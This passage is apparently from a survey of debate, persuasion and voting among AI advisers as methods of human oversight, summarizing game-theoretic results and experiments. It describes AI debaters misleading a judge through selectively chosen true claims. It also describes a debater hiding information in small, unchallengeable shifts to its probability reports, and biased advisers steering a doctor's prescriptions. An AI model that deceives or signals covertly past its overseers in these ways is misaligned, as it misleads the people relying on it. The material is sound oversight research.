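Debaters that can't lie may still mislead a judge who doesn't have time to hear everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, look for the best rules for this situation. In their model, a question has five aspects, each of which supports one side or the other, and the side supported by at least three should win. Both debaters know all five aspects and the judge knows none. A debater can reveal only aspects that support its own side, and the judge has time for only two arguments in total.

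A judge who always chose the same side would be wrong in 16 of the 32 possible combinations of aspects. The table shows the fewest wrong verdicts possible under each procedure.

| Procedure | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater makes both arguments | 4 |
| Each makes one, at the same time | 5 |
| Each makes one, in turn | 3 |

With a single speaker, the obvious rule is to accept any two supporting aspects. This gives ten wrong verdicts, one for each case where exactly two aspects support the speaker. A better rule accepts two aspects only if they are in the same group, where one group is aspects 1, 2 and 3 and the other is aspects 4 and 5. A speaker with three supporting aspects always has two in the same group, so it never loses wrongly. Only four pairs are in the same group, so it wins wrongly in four cases.

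Taking turns reduces the number to three if the judge follows this rule:

| First debater reveals | Second debater wins by revealing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The first debater wrongly wins if only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, support it. It wrongly loses if exactly aspects 1, 3 and 5 support it.

Under this rule, 3 is a losing reply to 1 and 1 is a losing reply to 3, even though all the aspects are equally important and independent of each other. This is because a reply also shows the judge what the second debater couldn't say. If the first debater reveals 1 and the second replies with 3, the judge can infer that the second couldn't use 2, so 2 must support the first debater. Two aspects then support the first debater and one supports the second, with 4 and 5 unknown. The first debater is right unless 4 and 5 both support the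 second, so the probability that it is right is 3/4. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has some pair of aspects where neither is a winning reply to the other.

Simultaneous arguments do worse because neither debater can answer the other, so the judge can't learn anything from the choice of reply. Under the best simultaneous rule, the debaters have to choose at random in ten combinations, and in those the judge is wrong half the time.

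But taking turns isn't enough if the judge doesn't fix the rule in advance. The three-error rule is then one possible equilibrium, but in another, the first debater reveals its lowest-numbered aspect and the second replies with its next one in order. This second equilibrium, which Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, produces seven wrong verdicts. They suspect that rules like the one in the table are rare in real life because they are hard to express in ordinary language, though an AI judge could easily follow such a table.

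Allowing debaters to make claims they don't prove can remove the errors altogether. Suppose the first debater names three aspects that it claims support it, and the second wins only if it can show that one of them doesn't. If the first debater has three supporting aspects, it names them and wins. Otherwise it has to include a false claim, which the second debater exposes. The judge checks at most one aspect and is never wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein set this procedure aside because they want to study arguments and counterarguments, but it resembles the summaries of evidence that Irving and colleagues proposed.

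The perfect result depends on the second debater knowing all five aspects. If it knew only 4 and 5, the first debater could claim 1, 2 and 3 every time and never lose, because, as in the bridge example, an opponent can correct only what it knows. The judge would be wrong in 16 of the 32 cases, no better than with no debate.

### When to reveal

The timing of disclosure depends on how the debaters' information fits together. Chen and Waggoner showed that traders in prediction markets reveal their information early when it is substitutes and late when it is complements. In a simple example, Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Each sees the current forecast and may change it. Once the outcome is known, a trader receives, for each change, the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

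Bob has only one turn, so his best choice is to change the forecast to what he believes. Alice can work out his information from this, provided that different information always leads to different forecasts. Her final forecast then uses both his information and her own. The total payment is therefore the same whatever Alice does on her first turn, and she receives whatever Bob doesn't, so she should make his information worth as little as possible when he speaks. If the two pieces of information are substitutes, she does this by revealing hers immediately. If they are complements, revealing hers would make his more valuable, so she says nothing until he has finished.

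For example, suppose two witnesses, Alice and Bob, saw a traffic light that was equally likely to be red or green. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first report reduces the average squared error of the forecast by 0.09 and the second by only 0.04, so Alice should speak first. In the ward example, the first test result raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 0.08 and the second by 0.17. If the hospital paid Alice and Bob for these increases, Alice would earn about twice as much by waiting.

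*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a different proof for markets that score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. It also uses a simple test, in which traders' pieces of information are substitutes if they are independent once the outcome is known, like the two witnesses' reports, and complements if they are independent before it is known, like the two coin tosses in the XOR example. If this carries over to debate, specialists who know unrelated facts have the strongest reason to wait.

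Chen and Waggoner's strongest results require the pattern to hold for partial and noisy hints as well as for whole pieces of information. In one of their examples, two signals each contain a copy of the same bit and one half of an XOR problem. A trader could reveal the shared bit immediately and hold back the XOR half. Whenever the traders' signals aren't strong substitutes in this sense, immediate disclosure by everyone isn't an equilibrium under some trading order.

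Information that debaters delay can still come out by the end. Chen and Waggoner prove that in every equilibrium each trader is truthful on its last turn. If three traders with strong complements take nine turns in rotation, the second and third reveal nothing until turns eight and nine, but the final forecast includes everything. A judge who stopped without warning after six turns would have learned nothing from either of them. If those two had known the debate would end there, they would have revealed their information by turn six. So announcing the end of a debate in advance is safer than stopping when the debaters seem to have nothing left to add.

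Alice would also have reason to speak sooner if the debate was quite likely to end early. In the ward example, her reward for waiting is twice her reward for speaking immediately, so she would wait unless the chance of the debate ending before her second turn was above 50%.

Alice and Bob compete for a fixed total, as in Young's game, yet they reveal all their information because the market pays for improving the forecast and does not reward holding anything back. But the market can pay correctly only because someone eventually learns the true outcome, so it has the same weakness as Shapley credit on questions that nobody can check.

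### True claims, chosen selectively

Debaters can influence a judge by what they leave out, even when they are honest and the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine which correct claims a debater presents, how it frames them or how it orders them. A debater can use this freedom to pursue its own aims. In their example, a debater argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage.

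Suppose four findings show that the bridge is unsafe, two about poor maintenance and two about a flawed design, and the judge has time to hear only two. A debater can win by presenting either both maintenance findings or both design findings. The verdict is the same either way, but who the judge thinks is to blame depends on which pair the debater presents. A score that depends only on the verdict is the same for both debates, so the pooled score is too.

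An opponent that knows all four findings might still not bring up the ones left out. It is arguing that the bridge is safe, and those findings are further evidence that it isn't, so mentioning them would hurt its case. Debaters competing over the verdict have a reason to challenge false claims, but no reason to supply true ones that neither side needs.

The theorems of Holland and colleagues cover a narrower case, based on the doubly-efficient debate protocol from 2024. One debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The debater shifts its reports slightly up or down to convey information. Each shift is too small to challenge, but over many steps the shifts can reveal a lot about a matter the judge wasn't asked to assess. The debater's chance of winning hardly changes.

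Holland and colleagues partly address this by letting the opponent challenge the average error over a series of recent reports. This catches a steady bias that no single report would reveal, although the judge has to do more checking. It works because each report can be compared with a correct value. But in the bridge example every statement is accurate, so the average error would be zero however selectively the debater chose its evidence.

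## Advisers with different aims who commit in advance

The debaters in the previous section mostly chose what to reveal after learning the facts. The developer of a language model makes this choice earlier, because the weights it releases determine how the model will respond in each situation. If a judge knows how several biased models respond, competition among them can, under certain conditions, give the judge all the information they have. But the main proof assumes that all the models have the same information, so it covers differences only in their aims.

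These debaters are more like advisers. The judge is a user who has to choose an action, and they care about that choice rather than about winning an argument.

### One adviser

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the basic model, Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. Before learning the facts, an adviser commits to a rule for which message it will send in each case. The user knows the rule, reads the message, updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem and acts.

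Suppose a drug helps 30 of every 100 patients. A doctor wants to treat those 30 and nobody else, and she prescribes the drug whenever it is at least 50% likely to help. Her AI adviser can tell which patients would benefit, but the drug's manufacturer built the adviser to sell as much of the drug as possible.

If the adviser reveals nothing, the doctor never prescribes the drug. If it reveals everything, she prescribes it to 30 patients. The adviser does best by recommending the drug for those 30 and for 30 of the other 70. A recommendation is then right half the time, which is just enough for the doctor to follow it. So 60 patients get the drug, twice as many as with full disclosure. The doctor makes the right decision for 70 patients, the same number as if she had never prescribed the drug, so she gains nothing from the advice.

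Commitment helps the adviser here. If it could choose its message after seeing each patient, it would recommend the drug every time, so the doctor would ignore its advice.

### Adding a second adviser

Suppose an insurer provides a second adviser, which has the same information and aims for as few prescriptions as possible. When the doctor can't tell which patients in a group would benefit, one of the advisers gains by telling her. The insurer's adviser gains if she would otherwise treat the whole group, and the manufacturer's adviser gains if she would otherwise treat none of them. Only full disclosure leaves neither adviser with a reason to reveal more, so the doctor gets all 100 decisions right.

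*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) generalizes this argument. Any adviser can reveal everything on its own, so in a zero-sum game each must do exactly as well in equilibrium as it would under full disclosure. Advisers may still withhold facts that don't affect the user's decision. For example, if the drug helps some patients for one reason and some for another, neither adviser gains by saying which reason applies.

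When advisers share some interests, as many do, the effect of competition is less clear. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that competition can either increase or reduce the information that reaches the user. They also find the exact condition under which it never leaves her with less information than the advisers would reveal if they colluded, whatever the advisers want. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains that, under this condition, each adviser must be able, without help, to move the user to every state in which she has more information.

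A second 2017 paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica covers advisers who can run any test of the facts, including tests whose results depend on the results of the others' tests. For example, an adviser could examine only the 60 patients that its rival had recommended for treatment. More competition then tends to increase the information revealed. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, use examples to show that adding advisers can reduce the information revealed if any one of three assumptions behind this result fails: the tests can depend on each other in any way, the advisers commit at the same time, and none of them chooses its rule at random.

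The general condition also fails when advisers know different things. If only the manufacturer's adviser knew which patients would benefit, the insurer's adviser could reveal nothing useful, and the doctor would again prescribe the drug to 60 patients.

A guarantee that covers every equilibrium is much more useful than a proof that a good equilibrium exists. When two advisers both know everything, full disclosure by both is always an equilibrium, even if both would prefer the user to know nothing, because neither can hide what the other reveals.

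### One adviser after another

In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) study advisers who commit in turn, each seeing the rules that earlier advisers chose. All the advisers start with the same knowledge, can run any test and know what the others want. The model has finitely many possible facts and actions.

In one of their examples, a user with four possible actions must judge how likely it is that, say, a bridge is safe. She starts at 75%. Her beliefs after hearing the advice must average 75%, but an adviser can choose how to spread them. The table shows the outcome for different arrangements of two advisers, A and B.

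| Who speaks | Her possible beliefs | Chance that she ends up certain |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50% or 100% | 1/2 |
| A, then B | 67% or 100% | 1/4 |
| B, then A | 0% or 100% | 1 |

A would like to leave the user's belief at 50% or 100%. But if B speaks second, B would respond to a belief of 50% by revealing more, which would move it to 0% or 67%. A therefore chooses 67% and 100%, where B has nothing to add, and the user ends up knowing less than she would without B. If B speaks first, A would respond to any remaining doubt in the way that is worst for B, so B removes all doubt at the start.

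In both orders, only the first adviser needs to say anything. Li and Norman prove more generally that every equilibrium outcome can also be reached in an equilibrium where all the later advisers stay silent. The first adviser chooses how much to reveal based on what the later advisers would say if it gave them a reason to speak.

The last adviser determines which beliefs are stable, meaning that it wouldn't want to reveal more once the user held them. Each earlier adviser can only remove beliefs from this list, so a new adviser at the start can only shorten it. Leaving aside exact ties in the advisers' preferences, adding an adviser at the start therefore never makes the outcome less informative. If there are only two possible facts, such as safe and unsafe, the outcome is at least as informative as before. With three or more, it may be neither more nor less informative because the user learns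 something different, such as whether a patient has one disease instead of whether they have another. Adding an adviser anywhere else can make the outcome more or less informative.

Li and Norman also find that committing in turn never produces a more informative outcome than committing at the same time. With two possible facts, simultaneous commitment is always at least as informative. An adviser that reveals more under simultaneous commitment doesn't risk a later adviser taking advantage of it. This comparison again assumes that tests can depend on each other in any way and that advisers don't choose their rules at random. Without these assumptions, the sequential outcome can be more informative.

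Extra turns add almost nothing in this model. Giving an adviser an earlier turn in addition to its existing one doesn't change the set of stable beliefs, though an adviser can benefit from speaking first and choosing among them. Li and Norman suggest that repeated rebuttals in courts and debates must have another purpose, such as dealing with private information or with limits on how much one argument can convey. Both factors were important in the earlier cases where further rounds helped.

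The advisers' order no longer matters if, for every doubt the user might be left with, at least one adviser would prefer full disclosure. Li and Norman's result requires checking only a finite list of doubts, mostly those that leave the user indifferent between actions. The manufacturer and the insurer meet this condition. In practice, the condition suggests choosing advisers so that at least one of them wants to resolve each doubt.

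*Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (Wu, 2018) shows that full truth-telling is always an equilibrium outcome when zero-sum senders speak in turn. There is also a little evidence from people. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information in turn, and found that the two revealed more in total.

### Biases that cancel

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a user with any number (k) of AI advisers, none of which needs to share her aims. The developers all commit at the same time to rules for how their advisers will converse, which represents releasing models with fixed weights. The user learns these rules, for instance from experience with the models. She then talks to each adviser privately over several rounds and chooses an action. She may have observations that the advisers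 lack.

Her utility, u(a, y), is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on her action, a, and the true state of the world, y. Each adviser i has its own utility, Uᵢ(a, y), on the same scale. The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to hers:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The constant c allows for advisers who are happier or unhappier than the user whatever she does. The error ε is the largest remaining difference across all combinations of action and state.

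Collina and colleagues give the example of advisers that want patients to get well but also favour their own company's drug. To put numbers on this, suppose that 40 of every 100 patients need drug A and the other 60 need drug B. The doctor's utility is 0.7 for each patient who gets the right drug and 0.5 for each who gets the wrong one. Adviser A's utility is 0.2 higher than the doctor's when a patient gets drug A and 0.2 lower when the patient gets drug B. Adviser B has the opposite bias. Each adviser would rather have its own drug prescribed to every patient, but the biases cancel, so the average of the advisers' utilities equals the doctor's.

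| Outcome | Adviser A | Adviser B | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets drug B | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Adviser A's preferred rule | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Full disclosure | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Without any advice, the doctor would give everyone drug B. If only adviser A were present, it would recommend drug A for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 others, and the doctor would be no better off than without advice. Neither outcome can be an equilibrium when both advisers are present. In the first, adviser A could raise its utility from 0.42 to 0.66 by disclosing everything. In the second, adviser B could raise its utility from 0.50 to 0.74.

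The same reasoning rules out every other bad outcome. Either adviser could disclose everything, so in any equilibrium adviser A gets at least 0.66 and adviser B gets at least 0.74. The average of their utilities is therefore at least 0.70. That average is the doctor's utility, and 0.70 is the most she can get, so she always makes the right decision.

For the general proof, let E be an equilibrium and F the outcome if one adviser switches to full disclosure. Write Uᵢ(E) for adviser i's expected utility in the equilibrium, and so on. No adviser gains by switching, so Uᵢ(E) ≥ Uᵢ(F) for each of them. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives

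w₁U₁(E) + … + w_kU_k(E) ≥ w₁U₁(F) + … + w_kU_k(F)

The left side is at most u(E) − c + ε, and the right side is at least u(F) − c − ε. The c cancels, so u(E) ≥ u(F) − 2ε. The user therefore falls at most 2ε short of u(F), which is what she would get if she knew everything the advisers know.

The proof requires F to be the same outcome whichever adviser switches. If adviser A's full disclosure led to one outcome and adviser B's led to another, we could not conclude anything about either outcome by adding up the inequalities.

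Nobody has to know the weights, and the biases needn't be equally strong. If adviser B's bias were only 0.1, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would cancel the two biases. A missing adviser is a more serious problem. Suppose some patients need a third drug, C, whose manufacturer has no adviser, and both advisers lose 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes it. No weights can cancel a bias that both advisers share, so the smallest ε is 0.1. The guarantee therefore drops by 0.2, from 0.7 to 0.5, which is what the doctor would get by giving every patient the wrong drug.

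Opposite biases also don't help if the advisers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose utilities sum to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. If each lawyer plans as though it were the only adviser, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge's expected utility is then 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone, compared with 2 under full disclosure.

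### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems, each for a different kind of user. All three hold in every equilibrium and assume the weighted-average condition with error ε. In the table, OPT is the user's expected utility if she knew everything she and the advisers have observed. V is the most she could get by talking to a single adviser that shared her aims completely. V may be less than OPT if messages are short.

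| What the user does | Further assumption | Her utility is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to all the advisers and makes the best use of what she learns | One adviser alone could lead her to her best action | OPT − 2ε |
| Reports her estimates honestly and chooses with some randomness | Her information and the advisers' are substitutes | OPT − 2ε − two further errors |
| Tests every adviser, then uses only the best one | None | V − 2ε |

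The first theorem is the one proved above. An adviser that can send everything it knows always satisfies its further assumption.

In the second theorem, even an adviser who cooperates fully may give the user only approximate estimates of how good each action is. If she always picked the action with the highest estimate, a tiny difference in her estimates could change her choice. The theorem therefore has her choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimate), where a larger β means less randomness. For example, if β is 10 and two actions have estimates of 0.7 and 0.5, she picks the first 88% of the time. Small differences in her estimates then cause only small differences in her behaviour, so it hardly matters which adviser she learned from.

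She pays for this randomness with a loss of at most (ln m)/β, where m is the number of actions. The other error comes from her estimates. If a conversation lasts K rounds and fails to reach agreement with probability at most δ, this error is

20ζ^(1/3) + 3δ + e^(40βζ^(1/3)) − 1, where ζ = √(3m/(Kδ))

The cube roots, which come from Frongillo and colleagues' theorem that agreement implies accuracy for substitutes, make the bound extremely weak. Even with two actions, biases that cancel exactly and an OPT of 1, the guarantee rises above zero only after about 10¹⁶ rounds.

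The derivation also appears to have a gap. Frongillo and colleagues bound the average squared error across all cases, but Collina and colleagues use that result to bound the error in each case where the conversation reaches agreement. The average can be small even if a few errors are large, so a corrected bound would probably need further terms.

The third theorem is more useful. The user compares the advisers in advance and chooses the one whose rule gives her the highest expected utility. The advisers she doesn't choose still care what she does. If she were getting less than V − 2ε, any adviser could win her over by offering the rule that is best for her, and the outcome would be the same whoever did so. The earlier argument with weighted averages then applies. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, had already found that two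 competing senders can be enough for full information. According to Collina and colleagues, that result relies on each sender having some chance of sharing the receiver's aims completely, an assumption their own result doesn't need.

In the ward example, picking one specialist was the worst of the three aggregation rules. Relying on one adviser does no harm here, because all the advisers know the same things, so the user has nothing to combine.

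However, the user has to work out how useful each adviser is before choosing one. That is reasonable for a hospital that can follow up its patients, but much less so for questions whose answers nobody can check. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes equilibrium play in a very complex game and that the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears. They expect the commitment assumption to become less suitable as AI agents change over time and carry information between conversations.

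### Testing the condition

Whether real AI systems meet the weighted-average condition is an empirical question. Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could arise by accident. If developers all try to match the user's utility but make independent, random errors, the errors average out as the number of models grows. By the paper's formula, with ten actions and ten possible states, 415 models are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence, though the user could still lose 0.2.

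They tested the condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate 1,000 scenarios as an ordinary person with common sense, and treated these ratings as the user's. They then had another model reword the instructions in 100 ways and collected ratings from each resulting persona. For MovieLens, they treated real viewers' average ratings as the user's utility and again compared them with 100 prompted personas.

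With all 100 personas, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single persona on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. Typical error, measured as the square root of mean squared error, was about 31% and 50% lower. These weights could add up to any total. Requiring them to add up to 1 made almost no difference on ETHICS and changed the reduction in mean squared error on MovieLens from about 75% to about 71%. On average, only about 18 personas received any weight on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. The results were similar when the personas started from six different outlooks, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ETHICS, or fans of six film genres for MovieLens.

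A simple average performed poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single persona. This is evidence against the idea that random errors will cancel by themselves. The personas were all made by rewording a language model's instructions, so they probably shared many of its biases. Models from different companies may have more varied errors, but they could also share some.

The third test used OpinionQA, a set of survey questions on topics such as gender, race and climate, with answers from people and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, the best weighted combination of models consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model did.

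These tests show that a combination can be closer to a person's views than any of its members, but they don't measure ε. Mean squared error is an average over many ratings, while ε is the largest error for any action and state. A combination that is accurate on 999 moral scenarios and badly wrong on one would have a small mean squared error and a large ε.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one adviser. Each adviser began by offering its own favourite rule, and the user chose the best offer. The advisers she rejected then took turns making offers that were better for both her and themselves, until none could make another. The simulations used two invented tables of utilities and one based on MovieLens, with up to five or six advisers. The researchers also calculated the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

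Her utility never fell below the theoretical bound, as the theorem requires. In some games it matched the bound with ε above zero, so the loss of 2ε can occur. In about 25% of the MovieLens groups, the bidding led to a better result for her than the worst equilibrium. Adding a second adviser produced a large improvement in most cases. These were calculations with fixed tables, so they don't show whether language models would compete in this way.

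### Advisers who know different things

In the model of Collina and colleagues, the user may know things that the advisers don't, but every adviser sees the same observations. The debate advantage is therefore zero by assumption.

Without this assumption, advisers can leave the user uninformed even when they want exactly what she wants (ε = 0). In the XOR example, each adviser knows one coin toss, and one toss is no use to her without the other. Neither adviser gains by speaking alone, so silence is an equilibrium, and it gives her a utility of 1/2. Full disclosure by both is also an equilibrium and gives her 1, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it.

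This trap depends on each piece of information being useless on its own. In the ward example, specialists who all wanted the right diagnosis would announce their results even if the others stayed silent, because a single result helps.

Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study advisers with separate knowledge. Two sellers each know whether their own product is good or bad, and each wants only to sell it. A buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 from a bad one and gets 0 if she buys nothing. The sellers commit to rules for describing their products. The buyer then chooses the product more likely to be good, as long as that likelihood is at least 50%, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

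In their first example, both products are good with probability 0.49, only A's is good with probability 0.15, only B's with probability 0.15, and neither with probability 0.21. It is then an equilibrium for both sellers to be honest, and each makes a sale with probability 0.395. If seller A exaggerated by sometimes describing a bad product as good, the buyer could never be sure that A's product was good. When both products were good, she would buy from B, which would reduce A's probability of a sale by 0.245. When B's product was bad, exaggerating could add at most 0.15, so A would be less likely to make a sale overall.

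If all four combinations are equally likely, the result reverses. If seller A always describes its product as good, it loses 12.5 percentage points from cases where both products are good and gains 25 from cases where both are bad, so its overall chance of a sale rises from 37.5% to 50%. If B stays honest, the buyer's expected gain falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Teja and colleagues show that under this buying policy, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to be honest only if half the probability that both products are good is at least as large as the probability that only A's is good, and likewise for B. With four equally likely combinations, there is no fully informative equilibrium.

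The sellers' aims also fail the weighted-average condition, because neither seller cares about quality. But if each knew the quality of both products, full disclosure would still be an equilibrium, since neither could hide what the other revealed. Full disclosure is not an equilibrium here because B can't expose A's exaggeration.

Teja and colleagues restore it by letting the buyer commit to a policy before the sellers choose their rules. Under one such policy, she buys from A with a probability equal to the chance that only A's product is good plus half the chance that both are. A's chance of a sale is then 37.5% whether it is honest or always claims to have a good product. The approach works for any initial probabilities, and they extend it to any number of sellers.

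However, under this policy a seller's chance of a sale is the same whatever rule it chooses, so honesty and silence are both equilibria, and silence would leave the buyer with an expected gain of 0. She can avoid this problem by making a stricter promise to buy only a product that she is certain is good, and to toss a coin if she is certain that both are good. A seller with a good product then does better by proving it than by being vague, whatever the other seller does. But if the sellers could be even slightly mistaken about their products, she would never be certain, so she would never buy anything.

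Another solution is to give every piece of information to at least two advisers. In the ward example, each specialist could see a different pair of the three test results. No specialist would know everything, and the debate advantage would still be 1/2, because two results give only a 50% chance of the right diagnosis. But any two specialists together would have all three results. If all three specialists disclosed everything, none could hide a result by staying silent, so full disclosure would be an equilibrium whatever their aims. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea, which Collina and colleagues describe as an error-correcting code. A group can convey everything despite any one member's deviation, even if no member could convey it all alone. Overlapping knowledge doesn't rule out worse equilibria, though, so developers would still need to give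 the advisers a reason to speak.

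## Exchanging answers and then voting

Researchers also use the term "multi-agent debate" for a cooperative procedure in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The group is usually more accurate than a single model, but most of the improvement tends to come from the vote. Exchanging answers improves accuracy further only if something in the exchange favours correct answers, such as a model's ability to recognise a good argument.

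In the usual version, each model first answers independently. The system then shows each model the group's latest responses and asks it to use them as advice for revising its own. After a few rounds, the system takes the most common answer as its final one. No model gains anything by persuading the others, and no judge weighs the arguments. The method aims to get more right answers, not to help a weaker supervisor check them, so good results are only indirect evidence about debate as a method of oversight.

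### What voting achieves alone

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 models, it would be right 85% of the time. But if each model were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right just 32% of the time, because the majority is even more likely than a single model to give the answer that each model tends to give.

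With more than two options, the right answer can win even if most models get it wrong. If each of five models picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the vote is right 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of models grows, if the right answer is each model's most likely one. Their guarantee is very loose for small groups. For five models that are each right 60% of the time, it shows only that the vote is right at least 10% of the time.

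These gains depend on the models answering independently. Five identical copies that always give the same answer are right 60% of the time, whatever the voting rule. If the five models all give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the other half, the majority is right 64% of the time.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, derive a limit on the vote's error in which N correlated models count as only

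N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the highest correlation between any two models' votes, from 0 to 1. Five models with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.8, and no number of models with that correlation counts as more than 5.

### Beliefs as counts

Choi and colleagues represent a model's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The model gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. In every round, it adds one to an answer's count each time it sees that answer, including in its own previous response.

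For example, suppose each of five models starts with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. Each model then sees all five answers and adds one count for each. If three answers are right, it has six counts out of ten for the right answer, and its belief stays at 60%. If four are right, its belief rises to 70%, and if two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the new belief is exactly 60%.

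The general proof is nearly as short. Let p be a model's belief in the right answer, S its total count and n the number of answers it sees. The theorem has a symmetry condition, which is that the average belief among the models it sees, itself included, must also be p. On average, pn of the answers are then right, so the model's expected new belief is

(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A particular debate may move the models towards the truth or away from it, but on average their belief in the right answer doesn't change, however many rounds they have.

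The final vote can still change, because the exchange makes the models more alike. In the example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time if the models vote immediately. After one round of exchange, all five models share a belief based on the same set of answers, which may by chance be unusually good or bad. If they then answer again and vote, the result is right only 66.7% of the time. Each model is as accurate as before, but the group is slightly less accurate because the models' mistakes are no longer independent.

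The symmetry condition holds when identical models all receive one another's answers. It can fail when the models have different beliefs, or when each receives answers only from its neighbours in a line or ring. However, Choi and colleagues prove that the group's average belief is still a martingale if every model receives all the others' answers and all the models have the same total count.

To see what this second result means for an expert, suppose one model is 90% sure of the right answer and four are at 50%, each with ten counts. Their average belief is 58%. After one round, learning from the expert raises the others' expected belief to 53%, but listening to them lowers the expert's to 79%. The expert's loss cancels the others' combined gain, so the average is still 58%.

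All of this assumes that a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one. Real models are usually also given the reasoning behind an answer, and a sound argument might be more persuasive than a faulty one. The theorem therefore identifies a case in which exchanging answers is useless, but only experiments can show how close real models are to that case.

### Debate and voting in experiments

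Choi and colleagues ran groups of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, two small open models, on seven sets of questions. In each round of exchange, every copy received all five responses. The table compares the percentage of right answers from a vote after two rounds with the percentage from a vote on the initial answers.

| Questions | Qwen, exchange | Qwen, vote only | Llama, exchange | Llama, vote only |
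|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.0 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| School maths problems | 88.7 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 80.5 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 55.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 80.3 | 80.3 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Common sense | 85.7 | 83.0 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless text | 49.7 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
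| Average | 73.8 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

A single Qwen model averaged 72% and a single Llama model 62%, so both methods helped. Voting alone was better on average, but for Qwen the difference came entirely from arithmetic. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged 73.4% with exchange and 73.2% without. Llama still averaged 2.5 points lower with exchange when arithmetic was left out. Longer debates did worse, averaging 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama after five rounds.

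Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of the individual models from round to round and describe it as essentially flat, as the theorem predicts. It was flat on most of the question sets, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. A martingale shouldn't fall on average, so exchanging answers probably did some harm there.

Earlier work may have found larger benefits from exchange partly because of how researchers extracted the final answers from the models' text. On the school maths problems, an older extraction method gave 75.3% for exchange and 67.0% for voting. When Choi and colleagues told the models to state their final answers in a fixed format, voting came out ahead, with 94.0% against 88.7% for exchange.

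Giving the models different roles had mixed effects. With roles such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of exchange scored 84.2% on medicine, compared with 82.4% for voting. With roles such as mathematician and lawyer, exchange scored 80.3% on the school maths problems, compared with 93.7% for voting. A role can change how a model approaches a question, but it doesn't give the model facts that the other copies lack.

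Another test measured how well exchange would work if a model never changed its answer after getting it right. Qwen's average after five rounds would be 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. A real system can't enforce this rule without already knowing the answers, so Choi and colleagues tried using the majority's answer as a substitute, for instance by having each model adopt it 30% of the time. This raised Qwen's average to about 76%, still slightly below voting.

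### Starting with more varied answers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, first give the models more varied answers to discuss. Their system generates more answers than it needs and keeps a group with as many different ones as possible. Suppose one of ten answers is right, seven share one mistake and two share another. Five answers chosen at random would include the right answer half the time, but five chosen for variety would always include it.

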